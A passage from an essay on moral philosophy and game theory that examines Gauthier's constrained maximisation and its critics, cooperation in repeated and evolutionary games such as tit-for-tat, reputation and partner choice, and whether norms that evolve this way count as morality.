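The calculation takes r as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that this suits a single newcomer joining a population of people who simply follow rules, but not a population in which everybody is choosing rationally. If everyone is choosing, r depends on what they choose, and each person has reason to become constrained only if enough others will. With p/q at 6, people have reason to become constrained if more than one-fifth of the population already is, and reason to give constraint up if less than one-fifth is. If nobody is constrained, the first person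 to become so has no one to cooperate with and is sometimes cheated. So even where the condition can hold, self-interest supports constraint once it is fairly common but doesn't explain how it became common.

The formula also depends on people meeting in pairs, so that Ann can refuse to deal with a cheat and still deal with everyone else. Uzan-Milofsky gives the example of athletes who all agree not to take steroids. A runner who suspects one rival can't take steroids against that rival alone, because doing so breaks the agreement with all the other runners. Roads and lighthouses raise a related problem, since it is difficult or expensive to keep cheats from using them. If straightforward maximisers benefit anyway, they lose little by being recognised.

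### The skilled deceiver

Some people are much better liars than others, but Gauthier's condition gives every cheat the same chance, q, of fooling people. In the population that is half constrained, where constraint earns 1.25, a cheat who fools constrained maximisers with probability s earns 1 + s. The typical cheat, who succeeds one time in ten, would earn more by becoming constrained, but anyone who succeeds more than one time in four earns more by only pretending to be.

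Gauthier thought that constrained maximisers would have good reason to become better at recognising one another. If they did so 80 per cent of the time instead of 60, they would earn 1.35, and a deceiver would have to succeed more than 35 per cent of the time to do better. But cheats have as much reason to get better at deception. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, notes that the argument may fail for particular people, depending on how well they can dissemble, what burdens it places on them and the situations they are likely to face. People have to judge one another by faces, habits and gossip, though pretending might be harder for agents that could inspect each other's code.

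On Gauthier's theory, a skilled con artist may have no reason not to rob pensioners, provided that he is right about his skill. This is hard to accept in a theory of morality, because most people think he has exactly the same reason not to rob them as a clumsy con artist has. The theory does still apply to the many people who wrongly think they can get away with cheating. But it applies to them because they are bad at cheating, which is an odd basis for a moral obligation.

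### From rational disposition to rational act

Suppose Ann is not good at lying and many constrained maximisers live nearby, so she becomes one herself. Ben sees that she is trustworthy and sends his goods. Now that his parcel has arrived, she will get 2 if she posts hers and 3 if she doesn't. Gauthier says that posting hers is rational because it expresses a disposition that was rational for her to have. Darwall calls this step the Inheritance Principle, which holds that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, so are the choices that accord with them.

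Parfit thought the step was a mistake, since it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In an example he took from the economist Thomas Schelling, a man is about to face someone who will use threats to extort something precious from him. The man has a drug that will make him behave at random for a while, and threats don't work on a person who can't respond to them sensibly. It is rational for him to take the drug, but this doesn't make what he does under its influence rational. Darwall points out that Gauthier can accept this, because Ann is following a principle of choice and the drugged man isn't.

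A case from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is harder to answer in this way. A man offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose you, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of your hair whenever somebody shouts "Eureka!" You press it, take the money and go home, where your roommate shouts the word while doing a jigsaw. This disposition does involve a rule, and it was worth acquiring. But pulling out your hair now seems pointless, because you already have the money.

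Carlsmith thinks it matters that the man paid for the button press, whatever he expected to happen afterwards. Ben sent his goods only because he expected Ann to send hers. This difference is real and explains why people want to be like Ann but have no general wish to be hair-pullers. But once Ben's parcel has arrived, it is as securely Ann's as the ten million dollars is yours. Someone who thinks that only consequences she can still affect can give her a reason to act will see no more point in posting the goods than in pulling the hair.

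Gauthier had more trouble with threats. A shopkeeper might vow to sue anyone who pays late, although each lawsuit would cost her more than the debt. The vow works well until one customer pays late anyway. Parfit thought that suing would then be irrational, however sensible the vow had been. Gauthier disagreed in 1986, holding that carrying out such a threat could be rational.

Parfit also had a more general argument, a dilemma. If the correct theory is that the rational act is always the one that serves the agent best, Ann should keep the parcel, even if the theory also implied that she should make herself trustworthy. If the theory is false, that implication is no evidence for anything. Either way, the benefit of being trustworthy does not show that it is rational to post the parcel.

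Darwall thinks Gauthier can escape this problem by starting with an ideal of the rational person and counting an act as rational when such a person would be disposed to choose it. Some moral philosophers similarly start with the good person and define right action as what that person would do. But Gauthier also says that a disposition is rational only if it brings the agent at least as much utility as any other would. Darwall asks why, if utility is the test for dispositions, it shouldn't also be the test for acts. This objection is more basic than the counterexamples, because it would still stand if Gauthier could answer all of them.

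The problem is hardest for whoever acts second. *On the Possibility of Ex-Ante Constrained Maximization* (Eroğlu, 2026) extends Gauthier's theory to people who act first, such as someone who builds a lighthouse before any sailor has agreed to pay for it. With the payoffs of the postal swap, going first is worthwhile whenever the other person is more likely than not to reciprocate, so even a straightforward maximiser might do it. Eroğlu argues that the sailors, who already have the light, should then become constrained maximisers, and appeals partly to repeated dealings. But the prospect of future dealings would give a straightforward maximiser reason to pay as well.

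### Gauthier's later versions

During the 1990s, Gauthier rebuilt much of his theory. Uzan-Milofsky reports that Gauthier came to see the prisoner's dilemma as the wrong starting point and replaced it with an assurance game, also called the stag hunt. He also spoke less about maximising utility and more about adopting plans and sticking to them, an idea he shared with the philosopher Edward McClennen.

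By the middle of the decade, Gauthier held that a person should carry on with a plan as long as following it leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Ann gets 2 by posting her goods and would have got 1 if Ben could never have trusted her, so she should post them. The shopkeeper would be worse off suing than if she had never made her threat, so she should let the matter drop. Gauthier had changed his mind about threats, and the new test seems to get both cases right.

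This test doesn't help with the hair example. Having ten million dollars and a sore scalp is much better than having neither, so the test implies that you should start pulling your hair. It also doesn't explain why Ann should compare her position with a past in which Ben never trusted her, when she can only choose between payoffs of 2 and 3. Moving to the stag hunt has a similar weakness, because it assumes that something has already removed the temptation to cheat.

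Gauthier restated the theory again in 2013, about twenty-five years after the book, replacing constrained maximisation with what he called Pareto optimisation. On this view, rational agents look for outcomes that can't be made better for one person without making them worse for another. Ann and Ben's empty boxes fail this standard, since both could have done better.

People never actually bargained over society's moral rules, so Gauthier asks them to follow the rules they *would* have agreed to. This raises the question of why anyone should keep a bargain that never took place. Carlsmith objects that people would have made far too many agreements in some situation or other for all of them to give reasons to act. If an eccentric millionaire had offered you a fortune this morning to become a hair-puller, you would have accepted, but since he didn't, you have no reason to pull your hair. Gauthier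 answers that following the hypothetical agreement brings society as close as possible to being a voluntary association. Many people would find that appealing, but the agents he started with in 1986 took no interest in one another, and they would not care about it unless living in such a society served their own goals.

The later versions of Gauthier's theory therefore describe an attractive way for people to live together, but they answer the Foole less fully than the original was meant to. Uzan-Milofsky similarly objects that Gauthier's idea of a "fully rational" person already contains the demand for impartiality that he was supposed to derive.

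### What holds the agent to her disposition?

Whether or not it would be rational for Ann to post her goods, we also need to explain what would motivate her to do it. She became constrained because it served her interests. MacIntosh points out that once Ben's parcel has arrived, the same reasoning favours dropping the disposition and keeping her goods. If Ben foresees this, he won't send anything, so a disposition she could drop at will would be no use to her.

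MacIntosh finds two accounts of constraint in Gauthier's book. On one, constraint works like a mechanism, perhaps a deep habit or a compulsion from hypnosis, which makes Ann post the parcel whatever she wants at the time. Such a mechanism might be well worth having, but MacIntosh argues that posting the parcel would then be neither rational nor voluntary, since Ann would have every reason not to post it and couldn't stop herself.

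On the other account, Ann has come to want to keep her word to people who keep theirs. Suppose doing so is worth an extra 1.5 to her. Posting the goods then gets her 3.5 and keeping them gets her 3, so she posts them gladly and doesn't want to lose the disposition. MacIntosh prefers this account, although it means giving up Gauthier's description of her as constrained, since she is doing what she most wants to do. She is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because her payoffs have changed.

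This seems to be the better account, and it makes the theory of rational choice much simpler. Ann needs only different preferences, not a special principle that allows her to act against the ones she has. But people can't usually acquire a preference by noticing that it would be useful. Someone who decides that a love of opera would help her career can go to performances and still find them boring. MacIntosh accepts that some people may be psychologically unable to acquire a preference for fairness, and thinks that Gauthier's argument could recommend only the mechanism to them. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier assumes that rational agents will internalise the disposition but doesn't explain how.

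Gauthier's own explanation relies largely on upbringing. In a passage that MacIntosh quotes, Gauthier expects society to shape people's feelings so that anyone who behaves as a straightforward maximiser will feel guilt. He introduces guilt after completing his argument for constraint, as a way of getting people to live by its conclusion, and does not use it as a premise. Elsewhere he says that people need a capacity for moral feeling to honour the constraints willingly.

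He takes the same view of the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon claims that a just man who had the ring would behave as badly as an unjust one. Uzan-Milofsky quotes Gauthier's reply that this man was never truly just, because seeing that a course of action is just engages a just person's feelings. A purely economic agent, however, would have no reason to behave fairly with the ring on. So Gauthier seems to accept that calculation alone won't make an agent keep the rules when nobody can see what she does.

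With the parcel in front of her, Ann needs to care more about keeping her word than about keeping the goods, but it doesn't follow that she needs to feel guilt. Harman's B cares about his promises in this way and never feels guilty. Guilt might be how most people come to care, or it might make their caring more reliable, but MacIntosh's solution requires only a preference for keeping one's word.

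That preference would give Ann part of a moral sense. She would care about the difference between fair dealing and cheating, and Ben would have good reason to trust her. But she needn't care about Ben himself. She might post his parcel on Monday and feel nothing on Tuesday when she heard that he had lost his house. Gauthier thought that people who cooperate on fair terms come to take an interest in one another. That is quite plausible for human beings, since colleagues and neighbours often do, but the argument from self-interest doesn't guarantee it for rational agents in general.

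Chiotis tries to do without the inner change, arguing that rational agents who deal with one another repeatedly develop social conventions that spread information about who can be trusted and make fair dealing advantageous. Ann would then post her parcel because people would hear about it if she didn't. This fits much of ordinary life, where few bargains are anonymous and final. But it gives her no reason to post the parcel if nobody would ever find out, just as the library thief who fears only the librarian has no reason not to steal when unobserved.

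## How does cooperation arise in repeated and evolutionary games?

Gauthier tried to show that Ann should post her parcel even if she will never deal with Ben again. If they swap goods every month, she has a simpler reason to post it, because Ben can stop sending his if she doesn't. Hobbes gave the Foole much the same answer when he said that people won't knowingly keep company with a man who breaks his agreements. David Hume wrote that he would do a service for someone he felt no kindness towards, because he foresaw that the other would return it. Skyrms (2001) quotes Hobbes and Hume in *The Stag Hunt* to introduce what game theorists call the shadow of the future.

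### How repetition changes the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose that after each swap there is a probability w that Ann and Ben will swap again. Ben uses a strategy known as grim trigger, which means that he sends his goods until Ann cheats him and sends empty boxes for ever after. If Ann always sends hers, she can expect a total of:

2 + 2w + 2w² + … = 2/(1 − w)

If she cheats now, she gets 3 at once and 1 in every later round:

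3 + w + w² + … = 3 + w/(1 − w)

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − w gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2w, so w must be at least 1/2. In the original payoffs, this threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1). Cheating gains Ann 1 point now and loses her 1 point in each later round, so it benefits her only if she expects fewer than one more round on average.

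Cooperation between rational players depends on there being no known last round. If Ann and Ben know that they will swap exactly ten times, neither has anything to lose by cheating in the tenth. Since they will both cheat then whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that real people cooperate about as much in long games of known length as in games of unknown length, except in the final few rounds. The argument for cheating throughout requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, and certain that the other is certain of this too. A slight doubt can make it sensible to cooperate for most of the game.

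Even without a last round, repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation. Suppose that everyone either uses grim trigger or always defects, and that w is 0.6. A player's expected totals are then:

| | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player uses grim trigger** | 5 | 1.5 |
| **Player always defects** | 4.5 | 2.5 |

As Skyrms points out, repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Each strategy is the best reply to itself, and grim trigger does better only if more than two-thirds of possible partners use it. If w rises to 0.9, that threshold falls to one in nine. Longer relationships help a great deal, but a lone cooperator among defectors still loses, the same difficulty Franssen raised for Gauthier.

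### Tit-for-tat

In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod told entrants the results before running a second tournament with 63 entries, and tit-for-tat won again.

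Tit-for-tat won without ever outscoring the program it was playing, since it can get 3 in a round only after its partner has got 3 at its expense. Its high total came from long runs of mutual cooperation. Axelrod credited four features: tit-for-tat is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it resumes cooperating once its partner does, and it is easy to understand. In the first tournament, the eight programs that were never the first to defect took the top eight places.

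Tit-for-tat has done less well in later work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it came fourteenth out of fifty in the closest rerun of Axelrod's tournament, held about twenty years after his book, and that the two highest scorers were far more complicated. One of them won partly because its designer had correctly guessed what other people would enter. No strategy is best against all opponents. For example, always defecting scores highest against players who cooperate unconditionally. When researchers trained strategies on a library of about 230 others, the ones that did well in many settings tended to cooperate about as often as the players around them, so their success seems to have more to do with fitting in than with being good.

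### Mistakes and forgiveness

Axelrod's programs never defected by accident, but people can. Suppose Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat and Ann accidentally sends an empty box. The next month Ben retaliates, while Ann copies his last move and sends her goods. The month after that, she retaliates and he cooperates. They take turns cheating each other until another mistake breaks the pattern, perhaps by making them both defect. Over a long enough game they average (3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.5 a round instead of 2, however rare the mistakes are. Grim trigger does worse, because a single accident ends cooperation for good.

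The obvious fix is to forgive some offences. Per Molander calculated how often a tit-for-tat player can do this without giving others a reason to take advantage. With the payoffs of the postal swap, the player can forgive half the time. A partner who always cheated would then get 3 in half the rounds and 1 in the rest, for an average of 2, the same as he would get by cooperating. If Ann forgave any more often, Ben would do better by cheating.

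A second repair is called win-stay, lose-shift. A player repeats her last move if it earned her 3 or 2, and changes it if it earned her 1 or 0. After Ann's accidental empty box, she has 3 points and defects again, while Ben has 0 and switches to defecting. Now both get 1, so both switch back to cooperating. The strategy's weakness is that a player using it against someone who always defects will cooperate every other round.

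Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated strategies like these competing over many generations, with players sometimes making mistakes. In their first simulations, defection usually took over. When the starting mix contained something close to tit-for-tat, that strategy nearly died out, recovered once defectors had no one left to exploit, and then gave way to the more generous version. In later simulations with a wider range of strategies, 90 per cent of runs reached steady cooperation, and win-stay, lose-shift dominated more than 90 per cent of those. In Bruce Linster's simulations, which left out mistakes of this kind, grim trigger generally did best. So forgiveness seems to help only where players make mistakes, though if they make them constantly, players learn so little from a partner's moves that defecting is best again. Robert Sugden also considered players who atone for accidental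 defections by cooperating more afterwards, an idea close to later models of apology.

### Reputation

All these strategies work only if the same two people keep meeting. In a large town, Ann mostly deals with strangers, who have to base how they treat her on how she treated other people. Biologists call this kind of cooperation indirect reciprocity, and Nowak and Sigmund gave a simple condition for it in 1998.

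Suppose that helping someone costs the helper c and is worth b to the person helped. People help a stranger unless they know that he refuses to help others, and q is the chance that they know his record. Someone who always helps gains b − c for each time he gives and receives help. Someone who never helps pays nothing, but gets b only from people who don't know his record, so he averages (1 − q)b. Helping pays when b − c is greater than (1 − q)b, which simplifies to:

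q > c/b

If a favour costs 2 and is worth 10, helping pays when more than one in five strangers know one's record.

*The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) gives the example of the Antwerp diamond market, where traders hand diamonds to one another for inspection without written contracts. Any trader suspected of cheating loses access to the market. Here q is close to 1, and losing the market costs far more than a stolen diamond is worth.

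A record of who refused to help can be misleading. If Ann refuses to help a known cheat, a stranger who hears only that she refused may think she is a cheat too. People then have a reason to help cheats, to protect their own reputations. Avoiding this requires gossip to include why she refused and something like a judgment about whether she was justified.

### Choosing partners

Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, argues that every explanation of cooperation in a real prisoner's dilemma works in the same way, by making cooperators meet each other more often than chance would. In the postal swap the amount needed is easy to work out. Suppose each person meets someone of her own type with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of a population in which a share x cooperates. The average payoffs are:

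- cooperators: 2r + 2(1 − r)x
- defectors: 1 + 2(1 − r)x

Cooperators do better whenever r is above 1/2, no matter how few of them there are. Living among relatives could raise r, and so could Gauthier's translucency.

People can also make cooperation more likely by choosing whom they deal with. Skyrms and Robin Pemantle modelled a small group in which some members hunt stag and others hunt hare. Members first meet at random, then become more likely to return to partners with whom they did well. The stag hunters soon find one another and prosper. If members occasionally copy whoever is doing best, and change partners much faster than they change strategies, the hare hunters gradually switch to stag. This is at least one way cooperation could begin when it is rare. If strategies change faster than partnerships, the group may end up hunting hare.

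The result depends on the game being a stag hunt, in which hare hunters don't much care whom they meet. In a prisoner's dilemma, defectors want to meet cooperators too, so cooperators also need some way to recognise or avoid defectors.

In *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013), Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argue that fairness evolved through partner choice. Suppose two equally good hunters catch 10 kilos of meat together, and either could easily find another partner just as good. A hunter who offers his partner 4 kilos will lose him to someone who offers 5, and a hunter who accepts 4 gets less than he could elsewhere. Over many generations, people who wanted to share in proportion to what each contributed would have attracted partners without being exploited. Baumard and his colleagues think this favoured a real concern for fairness over calculation, because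 partners look for signs that someone is only calculating, and people who calculate sometimes make mistakes.

This explains why people care about the size of each share as well as about who cheats, which the strategies so far did not explain. But the split was equal because the hunters had equally good alternatives. If one could get 7 kilos elsewhere and the other only 3, the same reasoning gives a split of 7 to 3, whoever worked harder. Someone whom nobody needs as a partner would get even less. In a commentary on the paper, *Modeling justice as a natural phenomenon*, Binmore (2013) pointed to game theory on another part of the problem, how people establish and enforce moral norms.

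### Who does the punishing?

Anthropologists often describe hunter-gatherers who share meat very equally. According to Binmore, they share mostly because the others would punish them if they didn't, not because they like giving up food when they are hungry, and they hide food when they think they can get away with it. The others first laugh at an offender, then stop speaking to him, and finally expel him. In ordinary life the penalties are usually so slight, such as a cooler greeting or a shoulder turned away, that neither side may notice them.

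Punishing can be a burden, though, and the rest of the group benefits whether or not they took part. Suppose one of ten foragers is hoarding meat. Anyone who confronted him alone would lose the equivalent of 5 units of meat, while each of the other nine foragers, including the confronter, would gain 3. The nine would gain 27 units between them, but each would rather somebody else did the confronting, since doing it alone means a net loss of 2. They could agree to punish anyone who shirks, but punishing shirkers raises the same problem.

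Getting people to punish is less of a problem when punishing is easy for them. Laughing at a hoarder takes almost no effort, and refusing to deal with a known cheat protects the person who refuses. When punishing is more of a burden, a group that expects to stay together can later treat its members according to whether they did their share of it.

Gintis (2006), in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, doubts that self-regarding people could keep such arrangements going, because in games with several players the resulting equilibria lack dynamic stability, meaning that the group may not return to them after a disturbance. He thinks evolution gave people emotions that make them care about reciprocity for its own sake and make them ready to punish even when doing so leaves them worse off. If Gintis is right, the forager who confronts the hoarder isn't making a mistake, because he wants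 hoarders punished and thinks it worth the trouble.

### Why stability does not select morality

In the 1950s, game theorists worked out which patterns of play repetition can sustain. Their result is known as the folk theorem, because several of them found it independently. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest average payoff to which the others can hold him if he responds as well as he can. In the postal swap this is 1, since a player whom everyone cheats can always send empty boxes himself. According to the folk theorem, any pattern of play that gives each player more than his minimax payoff can be an equilibrium, if the players are patient enough and can see what everyone does. The others hold anyone who departs from the pattern to his minimax payoff from then on.

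A threat to punish does little to deter if the person making it would have no reason to carry it out, as with the shopkeeper whose lawsuits cost more than she is owed. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version of the theorem in which carrying out the punishment is a best reply when the time comes. It holds for any two players, and for larger groups under a technical condition on the payoffs.

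Repetition can support mutual cooperation, but it can also support a pattern in which Ann cheats Ben every third month while he always sends his goods. Ann then averages 2.33 and Ben 1.33. If Ben ever withholds his goods, Ann will send him empty boxes for ever and he will average 1. With a 90 per cent chance of another round, he does better by putting up with the cheating. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this arrangement is as stable as mutual cooperation, even though it is exploitative and gives them less in total.

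Evolution can favour behaviour worse than exploitation. Skyrms describes a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that produces a poison that kills other strains, even though doing so reduces its own reproduction. The poisoners die out in a well-stirred beaker, but a clump of them can take over in a dish, where bacteria interact mainly with their neighbours. Stability alone can't explain why human norms are often fairer than this.

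Skyrms tried to explain equal shares in a 1996 book. In his model, two people each claim part of a cake, and if the claims add up to more than the whole, neither gets anything. Any pair of claims that adds up to 100 per cent is a Nash equilibrium, including 90 and 10. But in a population where people meet at random and nobody knows which role they have, claiming half has an advantage. If everyone else claims half, a person who claims two-thirds gets nothing, and one who claims a third gets only a third.

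An unequal mixture can also last. Suppose half the population is modest and claims a third, while the other half is greedy and claims two-thirds. The modest always get a third. The greedy get two-thirds when they meet someone modest and nothing when they meet each other, so they also average a third. A newcomer who claims half succeeds only against the modest and averages a quarter, so his strategy dies out. In most of Skyrms's simulations the equal split won, and it won more often when people tended to meet their own type. Fairness is therefore likely under some conditions but not inevitable.

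Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, claims that fairness norms evolved to select one of the infinitely many efficient equilibria in the repeated game that our ancestors played. He compares the choice to driving on the left or the right, where what matters most is that everyone does the same. His account of how fairness works starts with early humans, who he suggests insured one another against hunger as vampire bats do. Bats die if they fail to feed for several nights, and those that find blood share it with unrelated roostmates who have helped them before. A person agreeing to such a deal doesn't know whether she will be the lucky forager or the unlucky one, so she has reason to care about both positions.

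Binmore argues that people can easily go from there to imagining that they might have been somebody else. John Rawls made this the test of a just society in his "original position", where people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Binmore thinks ordinary people use something like it every day to decide who gets the parking space or whose turn it is to wash up.

Sugden, replying to Binmore's lecture, objected that drivers at a crossroads do nothing as elaborate as Binmore describes. He argued that whoever arrives first goes first because everyone expects it, and people then resent anyone who breaks the rule as unfair. This seems right for crossroads. Binmore's account fits food-sharing better, since people there risk ending up in the other position, but we would also expect equal sharing of meat if hungry neighbours simply had the power to insist on it.

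Binmore holds that fairness norms help people settle on one way of balancing power but can't replace power, and that the standards by which people compare one another's interests reflect who is powerful in their society. He asks what anyone would have gained by urging the abolition of slavery in ancient times, when Aristotle thought that some people were natural slaves. This may accurately describe which norms last, but it also means that a norm can do everything Binmore says fairness is for and still be badly unjust. That bears on whether rules with this origin deserve to be called morality.

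### Choosing how moral to be

None of these strategies requires feelings. A tit-for-tat player only has to remember the other player's last move, and someone who relies on reputations needs a record of what others did. The players in Axelrod's tournaments were computer programs, and their scores depended only on the moves played. Anger and guilt may well be what makes humans follow such strategies, as Gintis's view suggests, but an agent without either could follow them too.

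In *Angels and devils on our shoulders*, Gouri Suresh and Studtmann (2025) model two players who play an ordinary prisoner's dilemma once, each choosing a moral principle as well as a move. A selfish player counts only her own payoff, and an empathetic player counts only the other's, so empathetic players cooperate and selfish ones defect.

With the payoffs of the postal swap, two empathetic players score 2 each and two selfish ones score 1 each. If Ann is empathetic and Ben is selfish, Ben gets 3, and Ann also scores 3 because she counts only what he gets. One kind of equilibrium is for one player to exploit the other, with both scoring 3 by their own lights. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each chooses empathy with a probability of:

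(3 − 1)/[(3 − 1) + (3 − 2)] = 2/3

At that rate, empathy and selfishness score the same. If the payoff for cheating a cooperator rises from 3 to 4, the probability falls to 3/5. Agents are therefore less moral when temptation is greater, but the probability always stays above a half.

These predictions correlated with cooperation rates in three sets of experiments, at 0.98, 0.97 and 0.84. But two of the sets contained only four comparable games and the third only seven. The experiments also mostly involved anonymous strangers, whereas the model is about people who know each other well enough to empathise.

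The basic model leaves out any joy or sorrow that a player might feel about the principle she chose, so guilt has no part in the calculation. It does require a common scale for the two principles, and the result depends heavily on that scale. If an empathetic player counted the other's gains at half their value, the probability of choosing empathy would drop from 2/3 to 1/5. The agents can choose how often to be moral, but Gouri Suresh and Studtmann accept that such weights, like the list of principles on offer, have to come from outside the game.

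## Would rules that arise this way count as morality?

Two tit-for-tat players who swap goods every month behave much like honest traders, but bees and computer programs can also behave in ways that help others, and few people would call them moral. Even if cooperation is perfectly stable, the players might not think that cheating is wrong. They might also have the wrong kind of reason not to cheat, and no reason to spare anyone too weak to be worth cooperating with.

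### Cooperating and judging

In *The Evolution of Morality*, a review of Richard Joyce's 2006 book of the same name, Behme explains that Joyce takes morality to be the human capacity to make moral judgements. On this view, explaining why people help one another is not enough to explain morality. Suppose Ann never cheats Ben because the idea has never appealed to her. Most people avoid eating soap for the same reason, and few of them think it is forbidden. To think of cheating as forbidden, Ann would have to see it as ruled out even when she wanted to do it, and for other people too.

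Incest is a real example of this gap. Edward Westermarck traced the taboo to the sexual aversion that people feel towards those they grew up with. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf noticed that the aversion concerns a person's own behaviour, whereas the taboo concerns everybody's. Disgust at the idea of sleeping with a sibling isn't enough to lead someone to conclude that strangers mustn't sleep with theirs.

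A player can also follow tit-for-tat, defecting after the other player defects, without thinking that the other player did anything wrong. Models of reputation come closer to morality, because players must distinguish justified refusals to help from unjustified ones. But a program can do that by moving names between lists, without judging that anyone did wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* calls the missing ability normative guidance, which means being motivated by norms through judgements about how people ought to act. Joyce thinks natural selection favoured moral judgement, partly because the thought that an act is forbidden keeps people cooperating when temptation is close and the benefits are far off. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* gives empirical and theoretical grounds for doubting this hypothesis, but Joyce's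 distinction holds whether or not he is right about the origin of moral judgement. Gibson (2026) notes that researchers have studied the evolution of moral belief far more than the evolution of judgements about who is to blame, which Dill and Darwall put at the centre of morality.

### A model with anger in it

In *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, Volkov (2026) tries to answer several critics with related complaints. One of them, Justin D'Arms, pointed out that if people share cakes equally only because greedy demands fail, they don't need guilt, since "recognition of the lost returns should suffice". J. McKenzie Alexander, who had built many such models, came to think that none of them could explain morality. A modeller can call a move "punish", but the model works just as well if nobody in it *wants* to punish. Volkov illustrates the worry with people who recite two rules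 every morning, one for punishing unequal shares and one for giving up sharing if their neighbours do better without it. These people behave as we do, but they follow the rules as a means to success.

Volkov replies by choosing a theory of morality that a model can represent. It belongs to the family of views that Jesse Prinz calls epistemic emotionism, which hold that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. Psychologists often define an emotion by what triggers it and what it inclines people to do, and a model can contain emotions defined this way. For example, unfair treatment triggers anger, which inclines people to correct the offender, and one's own wrongdoing triggers guilt, which inclines people to make amends.

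To demonstrate this, Volkov simulated 200 agents who played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. Two cooperators got 3 each, two cheats got 2 each, and a cheat who exploited a cooperator got 4 and left her with 1. Some agents had no emotions. The others could get angry, which in one set of simulations worked like this:

- An agent who could get angry lost an extra point whenever a neighbour cheated.
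- If she had cooperated, she might then punish him, which cost her half a point and gave her 2 points of satisfaction.
- Her punishment took 2 points from him.

A cheat who faces punishment with probability p therefore averages 4 − 2p against such a cooperator. If p is above a half, he would do better to cooperate and get 3. The agents who could get angry were also slower to start cheating.

In these simulations, cooperators with and without anger could coexist. When Volkov made the anger weaker, some populations ended up with only anger-prone agents, including some who kept cheating. He counts those populations as completely moral by the emotionist definition. On his view, an agent is moral if it has a motive to avoid cheating and to correct those who cheat, even if it doesn't always act on that motive. Similarly, most people with a conscience sometimes do what they think is wrong.

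He calls the model "woefully bad" as a description of anger and offers it only to show that such a model is possible. It seems to answer Alexander better than it answers Joyce. Alexander asked for motives, and the agents have something that functions as one. But they get angry only about their own losses. None of them thinks that the cheat has done something forbidden, and none gets angry on a stranger's behalf. Volkov accepts that his argument works best for the simpler emotionist theories. It works less well for Gibbard's, which requires anyone making a moral judgement to have beliefs about emotions.

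### Does the emotion have to be felt?

Volkov admits that nothing in the simulation feels anything, but argues that the puzzle to explain is why moral emotions often motivate people to act against their own interests. Evolution can explain a trait only if the trait affects behaviour, and why these emotions feel the way they do is a separate question. He concedes that game theory will be little help to anyone who thinks the feeling is the most important part of morality.

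A functionalist would have to say that Harman's B, who forgot to feed the neighbour's cat, has guilt after all, because his wrongdoing prompts him to confess, apologise and pay the vet, just as guilt would. Harman would say that B has none, which is right if guilt is a painful feeling. But the two would disagree only about the word "guilt". An emotionist who defines emotions by their function therefore has no reason to think that B is missing anything that matters, even though emotionists usually look like Harman's opponents.

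Volkov also considers a psychopath who has learned to copy the choices of an agent who gets angry. He replies that such mimicry becomes less plausible as models become more complicated and realistic. That is a weak reply, since real people have kept up complicated deceptions for years. A more revealing test would be to remove any benefit from punishing cheats. Someone who only imitates anger will then stop, whereas an angry person will often continue even when it harms her.

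### The wrong kind of reason

Suppose a man who cares about nobody else finds a homeless man asleep in an alley, beats him up for fun and gets away with it. Carlsmith asks what Gauthier would say the attacker did wrong. Gauthier's answer would be that he misjudged his own advantage. The victim would have bargained for a rule against beatings, and the attacker would have gained from an agreement that included it, but people who could see that he was disposed to break the rule would have kept him out.

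The attack is then the same sort of mistake as saving too little for retirement. The victim's broken ribs matter only because they show why he would have wanted the rule. An attacker who felt guilty would be thinking about the man in the alley, not about what he himself had lost in a hypothetical bargain. People also blame the attacker in a way they don't blame a friend who sees a homeopath instead of having chemotherapy, however foolish her choice.

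Carlsmith extends the point to an imaginary system that has no consciousness, is useful to cooperate with, and "prefers" that nobody bring gummy bears into a certain patch of desert. On Gauthier's theory, people have the same kind of reason to leave the gummy bears at home as they have not to beat the homeless man.

Carlsmith once found this objection more or less decisive, but now finds it less so. Like many philosophers, he is sympathetic to the view that what people have reason to do depends on what they care about. Someone who holds this view can say that morality is a matter of caring about people like the man in the alley, but then she has no argument to offer an attacker who doesn't care. Gauthier can at least tell the attacker that he has made a mistake by his own standards. Gauthier's theory also allows a kinder person to leave the man alone for the man's own sake. Carlsmith adds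 that morality often does feel like a tax, as it would to one of Gauthier's agents.

Gauthier would probably say that the objection misses what he was trying to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, he argues that any system of moral constraints must be justified to the people it is meant to apply to. Narveson (2016), in *Social Contract*, defends him on similar grounds, arguing that because moral rules are directed at everyone and everyone has different interests, the rules have to be ones that all of them would agree to in their circumstances.

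An attacker who cares only about himself will be moved only by a reason about himself, so no reason can satisfy both sides by moving him and also being about his victim. Gauthier settles for a reason that moves him. Critics who insist on a reason about the victim have to accept that some people will never see any reason to behave well.

Evolutionary explanations are less vulnerable to this objection because they don't offer anyone a reason to be fair, whereas Gauthier offers the benefits of the bargain as the reason. If Baumard and his colleagues are right, people who really cared about fairness did well because others chose them as partners. Their descendants can then refuse to cheat simply because cheating is unfair.

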